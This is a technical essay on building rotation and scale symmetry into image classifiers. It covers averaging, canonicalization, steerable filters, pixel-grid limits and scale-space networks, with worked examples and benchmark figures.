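Averaging a trained classifier's scores over the whole group, as pathologists' software often does, gives the same exact invariance without new layers. Averaging over all four quarter turns guarantees invariance to them because they form a group, while averaging over an arbitrary selection of angles gives no such guarantee. Dieleman and colleagues describe averaging over transformed copies at prediction time as giving no guarantee, but their own simplest network gets the same guarantee by averaging the results from four turned copies of the image.

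*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) compared the network with built-in averaging to a small network whose scores were averaged over all rotated copies of the input during both training and testing. Their validation curves were bit-for-bit identical.

If the classifier's output is a map or a grid of features, the software has to undo each turn before averaging. *EquiVLA* (2026) does this for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and computes a list of features for each. The method moves each patch's features back to their original place. This step is exact for quarter turns of a square grid of patches, but not for other angles.

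The computation needed for averaging grows with the size of the group. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) shows that for very large groups, a random sample of transformations can approximate the full average, and that the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. The paper is aimed at language models, where a graph with 20 nodes can be numbered in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. For images, the result saves no computation. With eight transformations and 95 percent confidence, the paper's bound guarantees some reduction in orientation dependence only with at least 37 runs, while eight runs give the exact average.

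Building the symmetry into the layers can take much less computation than this. A layer that respects the eight symmetries can mix only features that transform in the same way, so in suitable coordinates most of its weights are zero. *Quick ViTs* (2025) uses this structure in a large vision transformer and matches the ordinary version with 61 percent of the arithmetic. But the network has to be trained with this structure from the start, and the paper's preferred version for upright photographs drops the symmetry in the later layers.

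### Turning every image to a standard pose

A third method, canonicalization, runs the large classifier only once. It first turns the image to a standard pose that is the same for the whole orbit. For the four-pixel images, it could turn the image until the largest value is at the top left. The image with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and its three rotated copies would then all become the image with rows (4, 3) and (2, 1). Any classifier that receives only the standard pose is therefore invariant.

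Turning an image so that its largest value is at the top left can fail when pixels tie for largest. For example, a quarter turn takes the image with rows 4, 4 and 1, 2 to the one with rows 4, 2 and 4, 1. Software that searches for the largest value from the top left finds a 4 there in both images and turns neither, so the classifier receives two different pictures from one orbit. A safe tie-breaking rule must compare the candidate poses themselves. It can, for example, read each candidate row by row as a number and take the larger, here 4412 over 4241. If two candidates are still tied, they are the same image and the choice doesn't matter. Another remedy is to average the classifier's scores over all tied poses, which, as *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) explains, removes the dependence on an arbitrary choice.

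Neither remedy prevents sudden jumps. If the two largest pixel values are 4.00 and 3.99, raising the second by 0.02 makes it the largest, and the classifier receives the image turned by 90 degrees. In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove that for many groups no rule avoids such jumps. Their examples are sets of points, but their theorem for finite groups also covers quarter turns of images.

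Let r be a quarter turn, and let k(x) be the number of quarter turns that brings x to its standard pose. Then k(rx) = k(x) − 1 modulo 4, because rx is already turned once. Suppose the posed image changes continuously with x. While x has no rotational symmetry, its four rotated copies are distinct, so k cannot change without a jump in the posed image. We can always move gradually from x to rx while avoiding symmetric images. An image is symmetric only if each pixel equals the one opposite, which imposes at least two separate conditions, and a set defined by two conditions cannot divide the space, just as a line cannot divide a room. So k(rx) = k(x), which contradicts the first equation, and the posed image therefore cannot always change continuously with x.

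Dym and colleagues also prove that averaging over two or three of the four copies with equal weights makes some continuous classifier discontinuous. Equal weights preserve continuity for every continuous classifier only when all four copies are averaged. Their solution is to use unequal weights, with a pose's weight falling gradually to zero before the pose drops out. In the four-pixel case, each pixel within 0.5 of the largest could contribute a pose, with a weight that shrinks to zero at that distance. An image with a clear maximum then needs one run of the classifier, and an image with near-ties needs more.

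*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) claims to achieve continuity by making the choice of pose depend on the classifier. In a simple version, each class takes its highest score over the four copies. The maximum of four continuous scores is continuous even where the winning pose changes. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns rules that choose a pose without using the classifier. However, the method again requires running the classifier on all four copies.

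*When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) compares upper bounds on the gap between training and test error. The bound for standard poses falls between those for full averaging and no symmetry, and a badly discontinuous rule for choosing the pose can be as bad as no symmetry. The bounds depend on a measure of data complexity, which differs among the three methods by at most a factor of |G|, four or eight here. Sverdlov and colleagues therefore do not expect a very large difference between standard poses and built-in invariance for small groups, though they warn that the bounds may not be tight. They also show that averaging does not make the scores change faster than the original classifier's do, whereas a standard pose has no such guarantee near inputs where the choice of pose jumps.

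### Standard poses for large pretrained models

Putting images into a standard pose is most useful when the model is too large to retrain or run eight times. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) places a small C_4-equivariant network before Segment Anything, a model with 641 million weights that outlines objects, and uses the small network to choose how far to rotate each image. As *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) notes, the large model then becomes equivariant whatever its weights, provided the network choosing the pose is equivariant.

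The network that chooses the pose can be an ordinary one. If it scores all four rotated copies of the image and selects the one with the highest score, then turning the image only permutes the scores, and the network selects the same copy unless there is a tie. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) uses a smaller pretrained network to choose the pose and reports the same accuracy on the original images as on average over the four turns. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) trained a C_4-equivariant network to choose the pose, together with a pretrained image classifier. With several settings, its training method was more accurate than an earlier way of learning standard poses, on both ordinary and transformed test images.

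*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses large pretrained models to find the version of an image that looks most typical. It also warns that the chosen version, although the same for the whole orbit, may be one that the classifier handles badly, such as an upside-down car. All four rotations of the image then get the same wrong label.

### Rounding and the angles in between

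On a computer, even the exact methods are exact only up to rounding. A quarter turn moves the stored numbers without changing them, but floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When the image turns, a group convolution adds the same products, often in a different order, so the scores can differ in their last digits. The label can change only if the margin is about as small as the accumulated rounding error. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem as long as no sum exceeds the available range.

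Averaging a finished classifier's scores over the four rotations is easier to make exact. The four rotated copies of rx are the same arrays as those of x, so a deterministic program that processes them one at a time gets the same four scores, though in a different order. Sorting the scores before adding them keeps that order from affecting the rounding. Choosing a standard pose is more fragile, because when two poses score almost equally, a rounding error can determine which one is chosen, and the classifier may then receive a visibly different image.

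A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only four or eight poses. In the nine-pixel example, the pooled maximum is 5 after every quarter turn, but it falls to 4.28 after a 10-degree turn with bilinear interpolation and to 2.84 after a 45-degree turn. The proof does not bound this drop, and other weights could make it larger. Extending the symmetry to such angles requires different filters.

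The exact symmetry still helps at intermediate angles because the pooled output repeats every 90 degrees. Turning a file by 100 degrees with bilinear interpolation gives the same array, apart from rounding, as turning it by 10 degrees and then by a quarter turn. The pooled maximum is therefore 4.28 at 100, 190 and 280 degrees, as it is at 10 degrees. For the same reason, if a per-input certificate for a p4-invariant classifier covers all angles from 0 to 90 degrees, it also covers the full circle.

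## The case for steerable filters and continuous rotations

A guarantee for quarter turns leaves out almost every angle at which objects appear. *Rotation equivariant vector field networks* (Marcos, Volpi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a car detector for aerial photographs. If the aircraft flies a different path, the same cars appear at a different angle, and the detector should give them the same scores. The angle is no more likely to change by 90 degrees than by 37, but the theorem for a p4 network covers only the 90-degree change.

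Supporters of steerable filters design the network for the continuous plane, where it would be exactly equivariant at every angle, and then try to keep the error from the pixel grid small. They can also argue that exact equivariance to quarter turns of the image file is less useful than it seems, because turning the aircraft that carries the camera, or the slide under the microscope, by 90 degrees permutes the pixels only approximately. If some error is unavoidable in practice, a small error at all angles may be better than no error at four angles and an unknown error at the rest.

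### Filters that turn by changing phase

Describe each point of a small image patch by its distance r from the centre and its angle φ. Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016), in *Harmonic Networks*, build their filters from circular harmonics,

W_m(r, φ) = R(r) e^(imφ).

The radial profile R sets how much weight the filter gives to each distance from its centre. The whole number m, called the rotation order or frequency, is how many times the pattern repeats around the circle. Since e^(imφ) = cos(mφ) + i sin(mφ), each complex filter is a pair of real ones. The designer fixes m, and the network learns R and a constant offset to the angle.

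The response of the filter to a patch F is

z = ∫∫ F(r, φ) R(r) e^(imφ) r dr dφ.

A counterclockwise rotation by θ moves the value at angle φ − θ to angle φ, so the new response is

```
z_θ = ∫∫ F(r, φ − θ) R(r) e^(imφ) r dr dφ
    = ∫∫ F(r, φ) R(r) e^(im(φ + θ)) r dr dφ      replace φ with φ + θ
    = e^(imθ) z
```

The second line holds because φ runs around the full circle. The factor e^(imθ) has length 1, so the rotation leaves the length of z unchanged and adds mθ to its phase, which is its angle in the complex plane.

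For example, take a patch with two bright dots on the circle where R equals 1. The dot at 0 degrees has brightness 2 and the dot at 90 degrees has brightness 1. For m = 1 the response is 2 + i, and for m = 2 it is 2 − 1 = 1. A 30-degree rotation moves the dots to 30 and 120 degrees:

```
                 m = 1                         m = 2
original         2 + i                         1
                 length 2.24, phase 26.6°      length 1, phase 0°
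after 30°        1.23 + 1.87i                  0.5 + 0.87i
                 length 2.24, phase 56.6°      length 1, phase 60°
```

When the image rotates by 30 degrees, the phase of the response grows by 30 degrees for m = 1 and by 60 degrees for m = 2. A filter with m = 0 gives the same response at every angle. Filters with m = 2 suit lines, which look the same after a half turn. A filter with m = 1 gives no response to a uniform line through its centre, because opposite points cancel.

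Applying a filter of order m to a feature map of order n gives a result of order m + n. A layer can add only results of the same order, because the phases of different orders turn at different speeds as the image rotates. Worrall and colleagues therefore keep separate streams of features for orders 0 and 1 and require the filter orders along every path to sum to the order of the final output, which is 0 for an invariant output.

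A single harmonic can detect only simple patterns. Weiler, Hamprecht and Storath, in *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs*, learn weighted sums of many harmonics,

Ψ(r, φ) = Re Σ w_jk τ_j(r) e^(ikφ), summed over all j and k,

where τ_j is a ring of radius j with soft edges, k is the frequency, and Re takes the real part. To rotate the whole filter by θ, the software multiplies each weight w_jk by e^(−ikθ). This makes the filter steerable, since its rotated versions are all combinations of the same harmonics. The simplest case is cos(φ − θ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ, where two filters supply every rotation.

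Marcos and colleagues instead rotate a stored grid of filter weights by bilinear interpolation, which they acknowledge makes equivariance only approximate. Steering avoids this interpolation by computing the rotated filter's value at each pixel from a formula. Even with steering, however, the image is still a grid of samples.

### The kernel constraint

Weiler and Cesa put group convolutions and harmonic filters under a single condition. At each point of the image, a layer receives a list of features and produces another. Let ρ_in(g) be the matrix by which a rotation or reflection g changes the incoming list, and ρ_out(g) the matrix for the outgoing one. The filter k assigns to each offset x from its centre a matrix of weights, which converts incoming features into outgoing ones. The layer is equivariant if

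k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹ for every g in G and every offset x.

The right-hand side gives the weights at the rotated offset gx by undoing the effect of g on the incoming features, applying the weights at x, and then applying the effect of g to the outgoing features. Once the designer has chosen the weights at one offset, the constraint fixes them at every other offset that G can reach from it. Rotations preserve distance from the centre, so the constraint leaves the radial profile free.

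For harmonic features with input order n and output order p, the constraint becomes k(r, φ + θ) = e^(ipθ) k(r, φ) e^(−inθ), whose solutions are R(r) e^(i(p − n)φ). This is the rule that orders add, since a filter of order p − n takes order n to order p. For the lifting layer of a p4 network, ρ_in is the identity and ρ_out moves each orientation channel to the next. The constraint then requires each channel's filter to be the previous channel's filter rotated by a quarter turn, as in the p4 convolution.

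If neither the input nor the output features carry any direction, the constraint reduces to k(gx) = k(x), so every filter must look like a set of concentric rings. Weiler and Cesa trained such a network on randomly rotated handwritten digits. It misclassified 5.21 percent of the test images, while an ordinary network misclassified 2.87 percent. Its features become invariant too early, as they do in a p4 network that pools over orientations after every layer.

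The constraint is linear, so any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. The software computes a basis of solutions before training, and training adjusts only the weights in the sum, so it cannot break the constraint. After training, the software can store the finished filters and run them as an ordinary convolution, so the network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same width.

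### Sampled orientations or continuous features

The designer still has to choose what the features are. A C_N network stores one number for each of N orientations, as a p4 network does for four, and can apply any nonlinearity to each number separately. But each feature needs N channels, and the network is equivariant to rotations by only N angles, even on the continuous plane.

An SO(2) network stores harmonic responses, which describe how a feature depends on direction at every angle. Two rotation orders are often enough, but the network cannot use ordinary nonlinearities. In the two-dot example, the response for m = 1 is 2 + i, and after a quarter turn it is −1 + 2i. Setting negative parts to zero leaves 2 + i unchanged but turns −1 + 2i into 2i, so the length is 2.24 before the rotation and 2 after it. Worrall and colleagues avoid this with a nonlinearity that changes only the length:

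C-ReLU(X e^(iφ)) = max(X + b, 0) e^(iφ),

where X is the length and b is a learned constant. Since a rotation changes only the phase, the operation is equivariant at every angle. Another option is a gate, which multiplies the harmonic response by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from a feature without direction. Both are less flexible than an ordinary nonlinearity because they leave the phase untouched.

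Complex arithmetic also takes more computation, since each complex convolution needs four real ones. By Worrall and colleagues' rule of thumb, a Harmonic Network with two rotation orders and 16 complex channels takes as much computation as an ordinary network with 64 channels.

As a compromise, Marcos and colleagues apply each filter at many orientations but keep only the strongest response at each pixel and its angle. The strength and angle form a vector, and the next layer takes the resulting vector field as input. Discarding the weaker responses saves memory but may lose useful information at corners, where two edges meet.

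### Where exactness is lost

The nonlinearity causes errors separate from those caused by rotating an image on a pixel grid. *Nonlinearities in Steerable SO(2)-Equivariant CNNs* (Franzen and Wand, 2021) examines networks that convert harmonic coefficients into values at a set of angles, apply an ordinary nonlinearity to those values and convert back. The nonlinearity creates higher frequencies. For example, squaring cos α gives ½ + ½ cos 2α, whose second term has twice the original frequency. If the network samples too few angles, the higher frequencies alias to lower ones and the features no longer rotate correctly.

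Suppose a feature depends on direction as cos(α − θ), so that it points towards θ. The network evaluates it at N equally spaced angles α, sets negative values to zero and takes the average. The average should not depend on θ, and with infinitely many angles it would always be 1/π, or 0.318. With finitely many, it is lowest when θ coincides with one of the sampled angles and highest when θ lies halfway between two:

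| N | Lowest average | Highest average | Difference, relative to 0.318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.354 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.327 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 2% |

*Gauge Equivariant Mesh CNNs* (2020) uses such a nonlinearity on curved surfaces and states the general rule that, with N samples, it is exactly equivariant to rotations by multiples of 360/N degrees and approximately equivariant to those in between. More samples reduce the error, but *Flexible SE(2) graph neural networks with applications to PDE surrogates* (2024) points out that they take more memory.

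A polynomial nonlinearity can be exactly equivariant. If the feature contains frequencies up to K, a polynomial of degree D produces frequencies up to DK, and 2DK + 1 sampled angles are enough to represent the result exactly (13 angles for K = 3 and D = 2). However, polynomials grow without limit for large inputs, so Franzen and Wand had to cap the coefficients to keep training stable. In their tests, networks with low-degree polynomials were slightly less accurate than those with the standard nonlinearity, which is only approximately equivariant.

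Even the polynomial version is exact only for data that can be rotated without resampling. Franzen and Wand treat the input as a set of points, so a rotation changes the points' coordinates but not their values. Rotating an image file, however, requires interpolation.

Small filters are another source of error. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has eight pixels around its centre, at multiples of 45 degrees. On these pixels, the pattern cos 4φ alternates between 1 and −1. Steering it by 22.5 degrees gives sin 4φ, which is zero at all eight, so the rotated filter is blank. Weiler and Cesa therefore limit the frequencies allowed on each ring of a filter in proportion to the ring's radius. This removes the worst errors but leaves small filters with few patterns. For eight-orientation networks applied to photographs, they used filters of 5 by 5 pixels, because steering 3 by 3 filters by 45 degrees caused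 too much error.

The pixel grid affects low frequencies too. Suppose we rotate the earlier 3 by 3 image, with one bright pixel just right of the centre, by an angle θ using bilinear interpolation, and then apply harmonic filters of frequency m with the radial profile R(r) = exp(−2(r − 1)²). The response at the centre should keep a length of 1 and have phase mθ.

| Rotation θ | m = 1: length, phase | Ideal phase | m = 2: length, phase | Ideal phase |
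|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00, 0° | 0° | 1.00, 0° | 0° |
| 22.5° | 0.75, 14.5° | 22.5° | 0.59, 22.6° | 45° |
| 45° | 0.71, 45° | 45° | 0.42, 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 1.00, 90° | 90° | 1.00, 180° | 180° |

A single bright pixel is a harsh test because it contains waves of every frequency, and interpolating the image causes part of the error. Worrall and colleagues blur the data slightly before sampling to reduce such effects. When they rotated a random input to one of their layers, the length of the response stayed nearly constant, with small periodic fluctuations that they attribute to imperfect anti-aliasing. Perfect anti-aliasing is impossible because a filter of 5 by 5 pixels, like an image, has finite extent and so cannot be band-limited. The nonlinearity between layers also creates sharp creases in the feature maps, which add high frequencies.

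On a square pixel grid, a C_N network is exactly equivariant only to those of its N rotations that are multiples of 90 degrees. There are gcd(N, 4) of these, so a C_8 or C_16 network is exact only for rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The same is true of an SO(2) network, provided any angular sampling in its nonlinearities includes those four angles. The C_8 equivariance theorem covers 45-degree rotations only for images defined on the continuous plane, which excludes stored pixel images.

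By the same rule, a network with 17 orientations has no exact rotations except the identity. Marcos and colleagues used 17 orientations for rotated digits, and Weiler and colleagues used 17 for microscope images of nerve tissue. Weiler and colleagues chose 17 because they also trained on copies of the images turned by 90 degrees, and a network already invariant to quarter turns would have learned nothing from those copies. They gave up exact quarter turns, the only exact rotations the grid allows, and the network still ranked among the top three in a public competition.

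### What more orientations do for accuracy

Rotated handwritten digits became the standard benchmark. Harmonic Networks reduced the error rate on it from the 2.28 percent of p4 networks to 1.69 percent without training on extra rotated copies, but used 33,000 weights instead of 25,000. In experiments by Weiler and colleagues, accuracy improved with more filter orientations, up to about 12 to 16. Going from two orientations to four almost always helped more than doubling the number of training images.

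They also trained a network with 16 orientations on upright digits and tested it on digits at every angle. On the continuous plane, its error would repeat every 22.5 degrees. The measured error departed from this pattern, which they attributed to the sampling of the images. Randomly rotating the training images reduced their best network's error from 0.880 to 0.714 percent, so such training still helped despite the built-in symmetry.

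Papers used networks of different sizes, which makes their results hard to compare. In 2019, Weiler and Cesa therefore trained 57 models based on one architecture, with 12,000 training images and 50,000 test images. They adjusted each model's width to keep the number of weights about equal, trained every model with the transformations present in the data, and averaged at least six runs. The table gives their error rates on rotated digits and the rotations that the filters treat exactly on a square grid.

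| Network | Error on rotated digits | Exact rotations besides the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.87% | none |
| C_2 | 1.32% | half turn |
| C_3 | 1.19% | none |
| C_4 | 1.02% | quarter turns |
| C_6 | 0.89% | half turn |
| C_8 | 0.84% | quarter turns |
| C_12 | 0.80% | quarter turns |
| C_16 | 0.82% | quarter turns |
| SO(2), nonlinearity on length only, orders up to 3 | 1.38% | quarter turns |
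| SO(2), best version with gates | 1.01% | quarter turns |

Accuracy rises with the number of orientations, not the number of exact rotations. C_3 has no exact rotation but does better than C_2, and C_6 does better than C_4 even though it lacks the quarter turns. This is good evidence that approximate equivariance helps a network learn, but an average error rate doesn't measure how much rotating an individual image changes its scores.

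The SO(2) networks cover every angle in theory but did no better than C_4. Weiler and Cesa attribute the sampled networks' success to their features' ability to represent any function of the orientation. Restrictive nonlinearities probably account for much of the gap, because gates alone reduced the error from 1.38 to about 1.1 percent. Franzen and Wand later applied an ordinary nonlinearity to continuous features at enough sampled angles and reported accuracy on rotated digits on par with the best networks.

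The advantage depends on the data. On upright digits, the ordinary network had an error of 0.91 percent, about the same as the C_16 network's 0.95 percent. The D_16 network, which is also invariant to reflections, had an error of 1.68 percent.

Photographs are mostly upright too, but their edges and textures point in all directions. Weiler and Cesa therefore built networks whose symmetry decreases with depth, and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The letters in the table give the symmetry of the early, middle and late layers. D_1 contains only a mirror reflection.

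| Symmetry by depth | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87% | 18.80% |
| D_1, D_1, D_1 | 3.36% | 17.97% |
| C_8, C_4, C_1 | 3.20% | 16.47% |
| D_8, D_4, D_1 | 3.13% | 16.76% |
| D_8, D_4, D_4 | 2.91% | 16.22% |

With the same number of weights, the equivariant networks had more channels and so needed more computation, and those with eight orientations also had larger filters. A narrower D_8, D_4, D_1 network, with about as many channels as the ordinary one, still had lower errors, 3.28 and 17.42 percent. On STL-10, which has larger photographs but only 5,000 labelled training images, the error fell from 12.74 percent for the ordinary network to 9.80 percent for a D_8, D_4, D_1 network of similar size. A version with 4.2 million weights instead of 11 million had an error of 10.57 percent.

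These gains come without a guarantee for rotated photographs. The final output of a D_8, D_4, D_1 network is invariant only to reflection, even on the continuous plane, because its late layers are designed without rotation equivariance.

### From convolutions to transformers

Steerable convolutions are still used, mainly for images without a natural upright direction. *Beyond classification* (2026), an astronomy paper, describes Harmonic Networks as a good benchmark, particularly when data are scarce. It warns that their performance depends heavily on the number of rings and the rotation order, which the designer must choose in advance. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* proposes a new implementation based on interpolation and reports better results than existing implementations, especially on noisy images. It still describes the errors caused by working with discrete images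 as small but notable.

Much of the recent work builds the symmetry into vision transformers. These networks compare the features of every pair of patches, and they need to know where each patch lies. If they learn a separate label for each position, rotating the image pairs each patch with a different label and breaks the symmetry. Some transformers use the offset between two patches instead. An equivariant design can then require the effect of an offset to change in a fixed way when the offset rotates, just as the kernel constraint requires of filters.

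*A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) extends earlier designs for D_1 and D_4 to other finite groups of rotations and reflections, and includes the ordinary vision transformer as the case without symmetry. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) also covers rotations and reflections and analyzes the equivariance error theoretically. *REViT-v2* (2026) builds the symmetry into a transformer that works in stages and compares patches within local windows. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) builds it into a newer kind of network that reads the patches as a sequence, whose order changes when the image is rotated.

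None of these architectures changes which rotations map the pixel grid onto itself, so a transformer designed for C_8, like a C_8 convolution, can be exactly equivariant only under quarter turns.

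## Scale-equivariant networks and the missing inverse of rescaling

Scale is harder to build into a network than rotation because shrinking an image loses pixels. Halving an image's width and height leaves only a quarter of its pixels, while rotating it by 10 degrees blurs it a little but keeps the number of pixels the same.

On the continuous plane, every rescaling has an inverse. Magnification by a factor λ > 0, written D_λ, turns an image I into (D_λ I)(x) = I(x/λ). Magnifying by 2 and then by 3 equals magnifying by 6, and D_(1/λ) undoes D_λ, so the magnifications form a group. Rotations return to the start after 360 degrees, but scale factors can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero, and a network can store only finitely many of them.

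### Two rows that shrink to the same row

Take a row of four pixels and halve its length by averaging neighbouring pairs:

```
[1, 3, 5, 7]  →  [2, 6]
[2, 2, 6, 6]  →  [2, 6]
```

No rule can recover the original from [2, 6], because both rows shrink to it. Enlarging [2, 6] by repeating each pixel gives [2, 2, 6, 6], which is right for the second row and wrong for the first. This enlargement therefore does not undo shrinking, although shrinking does undo the enlargement. Shrinking does compose, since averaging pairs twice gives the same result as averaging all four pixels at once, but because it has no inverse, shrinking stored images gives at best a semigroup.

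Exact invariance is as undesirable for shrinking as it is for interpolated rotations. If a classifier gives every image the same scores as all its shrunken copies, then [1, 3, 5, 7] gets the same scores as the single pixel [4], and so does a uniform row of fours. Rahman and Yeh (2023) point out in *Truly Scale-Equivariant Deep Nets with Fourier Layers* that such a classifier can depend only on the mean pixel value. Equivariance avoids this because the features can change as the image shrinks.

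### A convolution without inverses

Worrall and Welling (2019) built a convolution for this semigroup in *Deep Scale-spaces*. To shrink an image by a factor of 8, software should blur it before keeping every eighth pixel, because fine detail would otherwise alias. Gaussian blurs suit this purpose because they compose and their variances add, so a blur with a variance of 3 squared pixels followed by one of 4 equals a single blur of 7. The collection of all blurred versions of an image is its Gaussian scale-space.

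The amount of blur depends on the shrinking factor a, where a = 1/2 halves the image. Worrall and Welling treat the original as if it already had a small blur with variance s₀. Shrinking multiplies a blur's variance by a², so to end with s₀ again, the software must first add a blur t that satisfies

a²(t + s₀) = s₀, which gives t = s₀/a² − s₀.

With their value s₀ = 1/4, halving an image's width requires a blur of t = 0.75, and quartering it requires t = 3.75. Halving twice also gives a total of 3.75, because the second blur of 0.75 acts on pixels twice as wide and so equals a blur of 3 measured in the original pixels. On a pixel grid the two results agree closely but not exactly, since a Gaussian weakens the finest detail without removing it.

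A group convolution transforms the filter, and the proof of its equivariance uses inverses. Worrall and Welling transform the image instead. If L_s blurs and shrinks the image f by a factor s, their convolution and its proof are

```
[ψ ⋆ f](s)     = Σ_x ψ(x) (L_s f)(x)

[ψ ⋆ L_t f](s) = Σ_x ψ(x) (L_s L_t f)(x)
               = Σ_x ψ(x) (L_st f)(x)
               = [ψ ⋆ f](st)
```

The proof uses only the fact that shrinkings compose. In practice, the network keeps blurred copies f₀, f₁, f₂ and f₃ of the image, for shrinking by factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and computes

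[ψ ⋆ f]_k(z) = Σ_ℓ Σ_y ψ_ℓ(y) f_(k+ℓ)(z + 2^k y).

At level k, the filter samples pixels 2^k apart, with the same weights at every level. The index ℓ lets it combine neighbouring levels.

This guarantees that the features of a half-size image at level k equal those of the original at level k + 1, taken at every second pixel. The original's features therefore determine those of the half-size image, but the reverse is not true, because the original's finest level has no counterpart in the half-size image. The theorem covers only shrinking, and Worrall and Welling explicitly exclude enlargement.

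The missing inverse also affects pooling, because shrinking an image removes some features rather than just reordering them. Suppose the strongest responses at levels 0 to 3 are 9, 5, 4 and 3. After the image is halved, the levels start with 5, 4 and 3, so the maximum falls from 9 to 5. Pooling therefore does not make this kind of equivariant network invariant to rescaling, even with unlimited levels.

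*Scale Equivariant Neural Networks with Morphological Scale-Spaces* (2021) replaces Gaussian blur with quadratic dilation, in which each pixel takes the highest value nearby, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. This version did much better than the Gaussian one on datasets where shapes matter. The networks built on scale-spaces also handled new sizes better than ordinary networks.

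### Where the scale axis ends

The orientation channels of a p4 network form a cycle, so a filter that combines neighbouring channels never runs out of them. Scale levels have a last member. Suppose a feature has strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1 at the four levels of an image and would have 0.5 at a fifth level that the network doesn't store. Each layer adds to every level the value of the next one and treats the missing level as 0:

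```
                    level 0   level 1   level 2   level 3
original               8         4         2         1
after one layer       12         6         3         1
after two layers      18         9         4         1

half-size image        4         2         1         0.5
after one layer        6         3         1.5       0.5
after two layers       9         4.5       2         0.5
```

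Each level of the half-size image should match the next level of the original. After one layer, the 6 and 3 match, but the values at the coarsest level, 1.5 and 1, do not. After two layers, only the 9 matches. The error starts at the coarsest level and spreads to one more level with each layer.

To limit the spread of error, Worrall and Welling use filters that span at most two levels and alternate them with single-level filters, which spread no error but cannot compare sizes. They measured the error in randomly weighted networks with one to three layers and eight levels. The average error was below 1 percent of the features' length until the filters reached the end of the scale axis, where it rose sharply.

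Their results also suggest that mixing levels lowers accuracy. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, a scale-equivariant network scored a mean average precision of 63.5 with mixing and 64.8 without it. Ordinary networks scored 50.0 with the same number of channels and 45.7 with the same number of weights, though Worrall and Welling caution that these were small networks and that better results had been published. On tissue patches, scale equivariance raised accuracy modestly, from 87.0 to 88.1 percent, while a rotation-equivariant network reached 89.8 percent. Size may vary less than orientation in these patches because the scanner's magnification is known.

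### Treating scale as a group and accepting the error

The scale-space network can only shrink by factors of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is coarse for objects whose size changes gradually. Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders (2019), in *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks*, allow any spacing of scales by working with the continuous group and then approximating it. In one dimension, define a filter of width σ by ψ_σ(x) = σ⁻¹ψ(x/σ). A change of variables in the convolution integral gives

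L_s[f] ⋆ ψ_σ = L_s[f ⋆ ψ_(σ/s)].

For s = 1/2, filtering the half-size image with a filter of width σ gives the same result as filtering the original with a filter of width 2σ and then halving. The network therefore applies each filter at several widths. It builds the filters from Gaussians multiplied by polynomials, whose values at every width come from a formula, and learns one set of weights for all widths. ("Steerable" has a looser sense here than for rotation: it means that changing a parameter rescales the filter.)

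The identity holds for integrals, but the network uses sums over pixels and a finite set of scales. Sosnovik and colleagues tested networks with random weights on photographs and found an equivariance error of little more than 6 percent with 50 layers. This figure compares squared lengths, so the typical difference is nearly a quarter of the length of the features. The error grew when they shrank the images by a factor of more than 16.

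On handwritten digits shrunk to between 30 and 100 percent of their size, an ordinary network misclassified 2.02 percent, the scale-space network 1.97 percent and the scale-equivariant network 1.68 percent. Training on rescaled copies reduced the error to 1.60 percent for the ordinary network and 1.42 percent for the scale-equivariant one. On the STL-10 photographs, how a network treated the scale axis mattered more than whether it had one. The ordinary network had an error of 11.48 percent, and a version that kept the scales separate had 10.83 percent. A version that repeatedly took the maximum over scales in its middle layers reached 8.51 percent. But the version whose filters mixed neighbouring scales did worse than the ordinary network, with an error of 14.08 percent. Sosnovik and colleagues attribute this to the edge effect, an explanation that agrees with the Cityscapes result.

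In a second paper, *DISCO*, Sosnovik, Moskalev and Smeulders (2021) ask which filters satisfy the condition directly on pixels. Let L be the matrix that shrinks an image, K the filter on the small image and K′ the filter on the large one. Equivariance requires KL = LK′. When L shrinks by a whole-number factor, spacing out K's weights by that factor gives a K′ that satisfies this exactly. For example, suppose L averages successive pairs of pixels, so it shrinks the row [1, 3, 5, 7] to [2, 6]. Let K subtract each pixel from its right neighbour, wrapping around at the end of the row, so it turns [2, 6] into [4, −4]. K′ then has to subtract each pixel from the one two places to its right. This turns the large row into [4, 4, −4, −4], which L shrinks to the same [4, −4]. Using the original filter on the large row would give [2, 2, 2, −6], which L shrinks to [2, −2].

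For other factors, such as √2, they choose filters that minimise the average error over sample images. A single layer with random weights then had an error of 0.004, compared with 0.107 for the earlier method. The classification error fell from 1.68 to 1.52 percent on the digits and from 8.51 to 8.07 percent on STL-10. They also stopped the filter search early to test the effect of a larger equivariance error. Filters with equivariance errors of 0.240, 0.082 and 0.003 gave classification errors of 8.63, 8.25 and 8.07 percent. This is a fairer test than comparing different networks, since only the filters changed. Reducing the equivariance error about 80-fold improved accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

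### What makes the Fourier network exact

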